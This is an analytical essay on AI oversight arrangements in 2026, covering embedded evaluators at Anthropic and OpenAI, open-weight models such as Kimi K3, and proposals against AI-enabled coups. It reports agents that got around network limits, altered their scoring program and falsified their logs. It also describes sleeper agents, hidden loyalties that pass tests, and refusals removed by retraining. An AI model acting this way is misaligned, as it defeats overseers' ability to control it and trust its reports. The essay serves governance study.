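METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to financial independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR reports raising about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it could survive without any one AI company's goodwill, but it still needs that goodwill to get access. Anthropic could punish METR by ending its access, much as a plant in Gujarat could punish a strict auditor by hiring another, and METR's donors could not restore that access.

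No AI auditing arrangement requires audits to be re-checked. OpenAI now has four evaluators, but it has given them largely different questions, so they will rarely repeat one another's work. AI auditors also don't earn more for being right.

That last idea would be hard to copy, because the engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. In research published in November 2026, Anthropic warned that test results can change with small design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote, using the industry's word for a test. If two evaluators got different results, that alone would not show that one of them had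 been dishonest, but a re-check might still catch an evaluator who had skipped the work.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to METR. If auditors were drawn at random from half a dozen organisations with different specialities, experts in biological weapons could be sent to examine software that monitors agents for misbehaviour.

AI models also change faster than industrial chimneys. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November, so an Illinois audit of a model's behaviour could be out of date before the developer published it. An audit of the company's procedures would stay current for longer, which favours the compliance audit that Illinois chose, but sound procedures do not guarantee a safe model.

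### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when an assessment really needs them.

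Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what it removed. These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

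Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of a company risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage. Anthropic also plans a middle tier for evaluators who would see less than METR but could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

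*Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that nobody should describe METR's first work with these companies as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude, because METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one before it helps build the next. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to test scores, training data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the gain to Anthropic's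 use of its own AI.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of what METR concluded on trust, though METR did list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but the review drew only on an internal version of one Anthropic report, so it contained fewer secrets. An evaluator who sees more will usually have more to leave out, so the number of cuts is a poor guide to how freely it can publish.

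Anthropic could show the removed evidence to a second evaluator, either another organisation or the government's testers at CAISI, and let them say whether METR's conclusions followed from it. This would be the closest equivalent to the engineers' return visits in Gujarat, and Anthropic would give up little secrecy because the evidence would stay unpublished.

### A threshold that the company judges for itself

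Anthropic has promised to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

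A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided it had not crossed the line. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic could not have been confident of this after METR had put the speed-up at about 1.9 times. In Anthropic's partial defence, the estimate was for a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two close in ability, and 1.9 is slightly less than 2. But METR's range extends to 3, so the evidence supports doubt much better than a confident no.

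Unlike most of Gujarat's hired auditors, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for its host. Anthropic still made the decision, and would have borne the loss if it had decided otherwise. METR could not delay a release even after 11 weeks of work, whereas the Commerce Secretary had been able to stop Fable 5 in an evening.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against OpenAI, whether they do so in tests or in use inside the company, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR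 may set its own priorities within that run, and it also plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a consultant than an auditor. It will publish some of its findings but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the chance of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

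Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

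These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees at all, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which makes it hard for that employee to report a problem discreetly. None of the assessors can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

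Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. His dismissal gives him reason to be critical, but he had been OpenAI's contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what such work requires.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Narrow questions also make the assessment easier to check, because Apollo has four specific claims to test and readers will be able to see whether it tested them. A team without set questions might produce something vaguer. But OpenAI helped to choose the questions, and an assessor limited to them may miss a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

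### Self-policing, or the fastest check available

Supporters can point out that METR was working inside Anthropic with its new rights about a month after Amodei's promise, while the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Private groups can also hire people who understand these models and start work without waiting for a legislature. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who runs a security firm, called the access exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

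Anthropic compares its evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for another security firm, replied in the same collection that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They can read only a fraction of what the company produces, and the rest will go unreviewed. A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove the examiner.

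SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the industry to count as independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. SE Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which are evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. The ties also exist partly because experts are scarce, and the people best able to examine an AI company have often worked with people who now run one. A state register could require auditors to disclose these ties, and perhaps bar the closest ones, but strict rules would leave even fewer auditors to choose from.

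The criticism is harder to answer for the accord, because the companies control every step and a company that ignored the accord would break no law. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and OpenAI has published its own proposal for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the audits in that proposal depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state. For mandatory audits to work, Congress would first have to settle what auditors should measure and who is qualified to do it.

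The executive order Trump issued on the day of the signing dealt mainly with terminology. It told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton is used to handling secrets, so his office could in principle read the evidence that companies remove from public reports. But the accord does not require companies to send their audits to him or any other official.

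California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger way to get information. He sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A party to an American lawsuit can usually ask the court to make the other side hand over relevant internal messages. If the case gets that far, the state's lawyers may read the Slack conversations that OpenAI has kept from its assessors.

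## Open-weight models: control given to anyone who can run them

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching it. Anyone may download them, so Moonshot can no longer fix or stop every copy. This limits what an auditor's warning about the model can achieve. The files hold 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about a day and a half to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

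### Which powers pass on and which disappear

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can instruct, retrain and switch off their own copy without asking Moonshot, but they have no power over other people's copies. Nobody, including Moonshot, can recall the downloads, make users install an update or see what they do with the model.

Someone who holds the weights can try to fix a fault that Moonshot ignores. The software firm behind the CV-screening tool, for example, could retrain its model to remove a bias, if it had the skills and the computers. But a holder can also retrain the model to remove refusals that Moonshot trained into it. If Moonshot released a version with stronger refusals, careful holders might install it, but anyone who wanted help with something dangerous would keep the old one.

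Publication also can't be reversed, although an owner that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later. Moonshot could still have changed its mind between 16 and 27 July. An order like the one that switched off Claude Fable 5 could now end Moonshot's own service and stop downloads from sites that obey it, but existing copies would keep working.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

The same permanence attracts deployers, because a supplier cannot take away a model they already hold. Cursor, a coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of the start-up behind Cursor in August 2026, for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed to shut off access to its models on 12 November.

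In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but refused to supply any future models during that period, including its forthcoming Astra.

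The admission under oath gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for concern. But OpenAI also competes with SpaceX's models, and it alone decided whether the risk justified cutting Cursor off. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, so most users could have carried on with other models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that the rest could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but not for features such as autocomplete and background agents.

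On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has said what those protections are. Programmers kept their access to the existing models, but for three months they could not rely on it continuing.

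If Cursor had been running Kimi K3 on its own machines, Moonshot could not have set it a deadline, because a deployer with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model. Moonshot could still have withheld the next model, as OpenAI did immediately in August, because having one model's weights gives a deployer no claim to a better one.

### Who can run Kimi K3

Almost anyone may run Kimi K3, but few people have the computers to do it. To save space, developers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, may have 192 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would require eight of them. Moonshot's published files are slightly larger and would not quite fit on eight. A working system also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. A laptop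 with 32 gigabytes could hold about 2% of the model.

Accelerators commonly come in servers of eight, and running a private copy of the published files would probably take two servers. Rental prices vary with the supplier and contract length, but at an assumed $5 an hour for each accelerator, sixteen would cost $80 an hour, or about $700,000 for a year of continuous use. Fitting the model onto one server would halve the bill. A bank, a ministry or a well-funded criminal group can afford either setup, but a small clinic cannot. A programmer could afford to rent the servers for an afternoon, which is long enough to try the model but not to build a service on it.

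Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a company that runs a copy for many customers and spreads the cost. For them it is still a hosted model, under the host's control. But a customer who has a dispute with one host can look for another that runs the same model, whereas other hosts can offer a closed model only if its owner agrees.

### What holders still depend on

All hosts and private holders need chips, and Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, although Google, Broadcom and AMD are trying to take some of it. Licences matter less than chips. Willison quotes Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, which required any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its product. A stricter licence could forbid a use, but Moonshot would have to discover the breach and then sue,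 perhaps in another country, while the model kept running.

Holders depend most on the few organisations that can train such a model and are willing to give it away. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so if Moonshot is right, the public could download a comparable model 48 days later. That is probably the shortest defensible estimate of the lag between closed and open models, because it relies on Moonshot's own comparison and ignores the time Anthropic had Fable 5 to itself before releasing it. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes K3 only as "close to" the leading closed models, even though the government has every reason to praise a local company. OpenAI and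 Anthropic have also released newer models since.

If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing weights, existing copies would survive but fall further behind newer models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prevent that. Customers such as Google and OpenAI are designing their own chips, so Nvidia gains when more companies and governments train their own models on its processors. Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026) cites an analysis that puts Nvidia's commitment to open models at $26 billion over five years. Users of open weights who want to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic may end up depending on Nvidia for both chips and the next free model.

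Nvidia also agreed on 3 September to buy Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot published K3, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that developers could choose their own clouds and chips without having to use Nvidia's.

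NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site against its rivals. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that Nvidia aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027.

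It became less certain that Nvidia would keep its promises when Huang resigned on 12 November and the company did not say whether his departure changed its plans for Hugging Face. The board reinstated him 11 days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s Vision for the New Nvidia*. A later chief executive could favour Nvidia without openly breaking the promises, for example by listing models tuned for its chips first in search results. If the Justice Department made neutrality a condition of the sale, a court could enforce it. Even a biased Hugging Face could not control copies that people had already downloaded. Developers could also publish elsewhere, though fewer people might find their models.

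### The July letter

In July 2026, reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models started a dispute in the industry. Four days later, on 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" and did not mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 at the start of August.

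Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign. According to Infobae, Anthropic argues for tighter limits on advanced models on safety grounds. It also sells closed models, so limits on open ones would weaken some of its competitors. These reasons don't fully explain why it didn't sign, because OpenAI has also argued for tighter limits and sells mostly closed models, but it signed. Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the model files.

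### A limit on owners, or the loss of every stop

Huang argues that open weights spread leadership in AI across companies, institutions and communities. An owner cannot cut off a deployer who has a copy, and a government cannot stop every user by sending one letter. A free alternative also limits what the owners of closed models can charge or demand. The argument against openness is that if nobody can stop every user, nobody can reliably stop one who is using the model to break into a hospital's computers.

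The signatories replied in their letter that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can be breached or misused. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards showed this. But Anthropic could strengthen those safeguards for every user at once, and Moonshot could not do that for copies that other people hold.

Enforcers can still stop some uses of open-weight models. Because Kimi K3 needs so much hardware, most people will use it through hosts, and a court can order a host within its jurisdiction to stop. A cloud company can also close the account of a customer who rents its machines for crime. Enforcement fails when someone secretly runs the model on their own machines, or when a host operates from a country that will not cooperate. More people will be able to run a model this capable on their own machines as accelerators get cheaper and smaller models catch up with K3, so the high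 cost of running K3 gives only temporary protection.

Researchers could test whether open weights limit owners' power by tracking what deployers do after an owner raises prices, tightens its terms or threatens to cut them off. If many deployers move to an open model within weeks, the owner has less power than its contract suggests. If most wait for the owner to relent, it has lost little power. If two or three hosts handle nearly all the use of open models, those hosts have gained the power instead. Menlo Ventures' figures show that businesses use open models, but not whether any business could fall back on them quickly.

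The danger is easier to test in a laboratory, where testers could compare what attackers achieve with Kimi K3 and with the tools they already had, including closed models with known bypasses. Testers should first retrain K3 to remove its refusals, since a determined attacker would do the same. If the retrained model adds little, losing the power to recall it matters little. If it helps attackers nearly as much as Claude Mythos 5 would, Moonshot has given everyone something that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general sale. Records of real attacks would also help, but investigators will undercount these attacks because a criminal who runs a private copy leaves no logs with a supplier.

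These results can affect a developer's decision to publish the weights only if it gets them beforehand. It could offer the model as a hosted service for several months, watch how people misuse it, let outsiders test a retrained copy under supervision, and then decide. Deployers would wait longer for a model they could run themselves, and a rival might publish first. Moonshot left eleven days between launching its model and publishing the weights, which gave outsiders very little time for such tests.

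## Proposals to stop a few insiders from taking control

A company can keep its best model's abilities to itself by not publishing the weights, and the people who run it may then be able to do things that nobody outside can match or even see. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI far more capable than that of 2025 to seize control of a country. The researchers worry most about the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

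### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough if the rest of the army stood aside, but anyone the plotters approached could refuse or report them. Afterwards the new rulers still needed people to run the ministries and the economy, so strikes and disobedience could weaken them. Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people's cooperation in three ways.

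A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only him. This can happen without anyone planning it. In one scenario, an army under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow the law and to obey the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Any of the hundreds of people in a human battalion might object to such an order, whereas robots that run the same model will probably all obey or all refuse.

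A leader could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its institution while working for him. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his research staff with obedient AI, and he orders it to train the next model to serve him secretly. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Several generations later, an army buys weapons that run on one of these models. The army may test the weapons carefully, but by then the model has learned to pass such tests.

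A few people with exclusive access to powerful AI might be able to take control even if the army uses no AI. If their AI was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and weapons design, they could break into other people's systems, or have automated factories build drones without employing anyone who might reveal the plan. Forethought expects fewer companies to keep developing the most advanced AI as costs rise, and the first to automate its research may get much further ahead of the others. Inside each company, AI may replace researchers while security rules reserve the strongest models for senior staff.

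*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about internal deployment, a company's use of a model it has not released. Because outsiders cannot see such a model, a company could gain a great deal of power before any government noticed. The paper reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and finds that the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. Illinois has since reduced this ambiguity by requiring developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks.

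### Which premises rest on evidence

Historians have documented how coups depend on people. In experiments, researchers have also trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Putting it into a major model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

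A real incident suggests that noticing unusual activity is not enough. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing between May and July 2026 got around network restrictions, altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so this was not a hidden loyalty. But even with full access to its own systems, OpenAI took about two months to understand what was happening in them. A loyalty that a skilled insider had designed to escape notice should be harder to find.

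The rest of the argument is a forecast that depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Most of its military scenarios also depend on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such AI, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

METR's report on Anthropic already gives some support to the forecast that AI will speed up AI research. There is less support for the forecast that one company will pull far ahead, because Kimi K3 followed Claude Fable 5 so soon. If the gap stays that small, exclusive access will not last long, but comparing released models cannot show how good a company's unreleased ones are.

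### Who would carry out each remedy

A company can include rules against helping a coup in its behaviour standard, as Anthropic has done, and in its contracts with governments. Forethought considers contracts especially promising because a government cannot change one on its own. But a government can exclude a supplier whose terms it dislikes and buy from another, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

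Governments would have to make other rules, including a ban on using state AI to serve a political party and a limit on how many autonomous weapons one person may command. A legislature would have to put these rules into law, because a president could withdraw a ministry's policy.

To search for hidden loyalties, auditors would need the model's weights, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code, which only the company can provide. Forethought prefers outside auditors but suggests that, if a company refuses them full access, an internal team do the deeper work and outsiders do what they can. That fallback is weak when the suspect is the chief executive, because the internal team works for him. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI comes close to such an audit, but it looks for models that secretly work against the company. A model secretly loyal to OpenAI's leader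 might never work against the company, so finding it could take a different search.

Companies can also make a hidden loyalty harder to insert by putting different teams in charge of different stages of training and having several people review every change to the code. They can take a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights, and store copies in several safe places. If someone alters the weights later, the fingerprint will no longer match, but this check can't detect a loyalty that was already there when the company took the fingerprint. To test all these defences together, Forethought wants a team of friendly attackers to try to plant a loyalty and get it past the auditors.

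Employees, board members, auditors and politicians from all the main parties would get access to the models that the company's executives use. Sharing access would also be up to the company at first, although a government could require it. Forethought would usually give the public access to strategic planning abilities, give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and give nobody weapons research abilities without supervision from several government bodies. Anthropic has taken steps in this direction by sharing Claude Mythos 5 with cybersecurity partners and promising US officials early access to some future models. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the officials answer to the president, who is one of the people this sharing is meant to guard against.

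The last remedy, which only governments can carry out, is to buy military AI from several suppliers. If one supplier's weapons had a hidden loyalty, only part of the army would be affected, and the rest could resist. The suppliers' own supply chains must also be separate. If three drone makers all use the same company's AI to design their drones, one compromised model could corrupt all three designs. The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, but it wants the same "any lawful use" clause from all of them. Having several suppliers does little to protect against a disloyal customer if they have all agreed to obey it.

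A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards in the process. Forethought replies that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. That is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, so it is safer to put some controls where the leader cannot remove them alone.

### How many signatures to require

To launch an American nuclear missile, two officers must turn separate keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Forethought suggests a similar rule for large groups of autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve an order before it took effect, with more approvals required for a bigger change of objective, and a court might be able to veto it.

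The right number of signatures depends on how likely key holders are to abuse their keys and how likely they are to be unavailable. Suppose, for illustration, that five people hold keys to a model, and the company needs a set number of their signatures to retrain it. Suppose also that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the key and a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day.

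If one signature is enough, abuse succeeds unless all five holders are honest. With a 5% chance that each holder is dishonest, the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the rule requires three signatures, at least three holders must be dishonest at once. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that exactly three are dishonest is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.11%. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five brings it to 0.12%. Replacing the 5% chance of dishonesty with a 10% chance of absence in the three-signature calculation gives the chance that absences would block a legitimate change.

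| Signatures required out of five | Abuse succeeds | Legitimate action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures instead of one makes abuse nearly 200 times less likely and blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate changes. Requiring all five makes abuse almost impossible but blocks about 40% of them.

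This protection fails if one person appoints all five. A chief executive could choose people who sign whatever he signs. The chance of abuse would then be his own 5%, however many signatures the rule required, which is more than 40 times the risk with three independent signatures. Appointees' illness and travel would still cause delays. Weaker ties between signers also raise the risk. If there is a 1% chance that some shared pressure, such as a war scare, makes all five sign, the risk of abuse under the three-signature rule rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the risk with independent signers.

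Stix and colleagues propose a board and a team inside each company to supervise its use of unreleased models, with tiers of access based on what each person needs. Neither body would do much to constrain a chief executive who can appoint and dismiss its members. A rule requiring signed approval also fails against anyone who can copy the model's weights to a computer that does not enforce it, so Forethought wants security that works even against the most senior executives.

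Stopping a model can usually require fewer signatures than changing it, because a mistaken stop is easier to undo, while a harmful change made by retraining could go unnoticed for years. Suppose any two of the five holders can switch off the hospital's booking assistant. There is a 2.3% chance that two of them are willing to do so for a bad reason, and the hospital would then go back to the telephone for a while. The chance that absences block a necessary stop is only 0.05%.

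Weapons are an exception, because an enemy would pay well to have them shut down during a battle. An army could let two people ground a fleet of drones for an hour but require more signatures to keep it grounded. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI companies, under which only an independent body could extend a short emergency stop.

### Two proposals from 2026, and whether they create a veto

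Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person be responsible for every consequential decision about an AI system. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would have to show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. The record would not give anyone a veto, so an executive could still override a warning, but could not later blame a committee.

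One proposal would place a team of outside supervisors inside each AI company, with an employee's access and pay from a pool funded by all the companies. The team's head could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The company could not dismiss the team's head.

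The veto would at first depend on a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw from it or move the work abroad. They think a law will eventually be necessary. For now they ask companies only to record their decisions and to publish who holds each power, how long each new system took to build and to check, and what must be finished before the next step. These measures are useful but would not stop a company from going ahead. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

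Even if backed by law, the supervisor's list would miss part of what Forethought fears. A chief executive might give an existing model a hidden loyalty by retraining it slightly, which could take far less computing power than the threshold, and then use the model inside the company without releasing it. A rule aimed at insiders would have to cover any change, however small, to the weights of a powerful model.

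*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of power in society, alongside people, states and businesses, though it does not claim that AI is a person. It draws on constitutional theory and proposes dividing power so that no holder can dominate, as James Madison wanted when he helped to design the US Constitution. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Independent bodies could demand documents and punish violations.

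A legislature could make the local veto enforceable by enacting it, but a town that kept an AI system out of its own services could not stop a company from misusing the same system at headquarters. Oversight bodies with the power to demand documents might uncover a plot, but only if they knew what to ask for. The human override could even help a plotter, because if the head of state holds it, a system that would have refused an illegal order has to carry it out. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer these measures as examples and leave the legal details to others, including who would hold each veto and how a court would enforce it. They also warn that committees may multiply while decisions stall.

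### Leaks, capture and delay

Sharing a dangerous ability gives more people the chance to misuse it. If five bodies can each use a powerful hacking model without the others' consent, as under the one-signature rule, the earlier figures imply a 23% chance that at least one is willing to abuse it. With a single user the chance is 5%, but nobody else has the means to resist. Forethought accepts this trade-off and wants several parties to monitor each use of the most dangerous abilities. Another option is to let many people read the logs but require several signatures to run the model.

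Each additional overseer is another person to bribe, threaten or replace. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and the auditor approved its accounts. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Forethought sees the same danger in one possible remedy, a committee to interpret a model's rules in unclear cases. If widely used AI systems deferred to the committee completely, its members could stage a coup themselves. A bribed overseer does less harm if it can only block actions, because the briber could delay the company but could not give its model orders.

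One objection to these controls is that a company that waits for approval may lose its lead to rivals that don't. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor's power to stop training and releases take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. That would protect signatories from losing ground to one another, but not to a company that refuses to sign. The objection is also weaker for controls that cause less delay, such as having a second team review changes to the training code, which takes far less time than pausing a training run.

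### If one company gets far ahead

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a short lead could become decisive. In June 2026 the leading companies were within a few months of one another. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of research at the old pace. The police and the army might then have only one supplier whose AI was good enough to protect them, including from that supplier's own AI, so buying from several companies would no longer help. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

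Cotra is interested in two measures, both of which outsiders would have to verify. The first would require a company to sell access to any model it uses internally. The second would require it to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Keeping several companies level with each other is a more obvious approach, but she points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety work and that nobody could engineer a precise tie.

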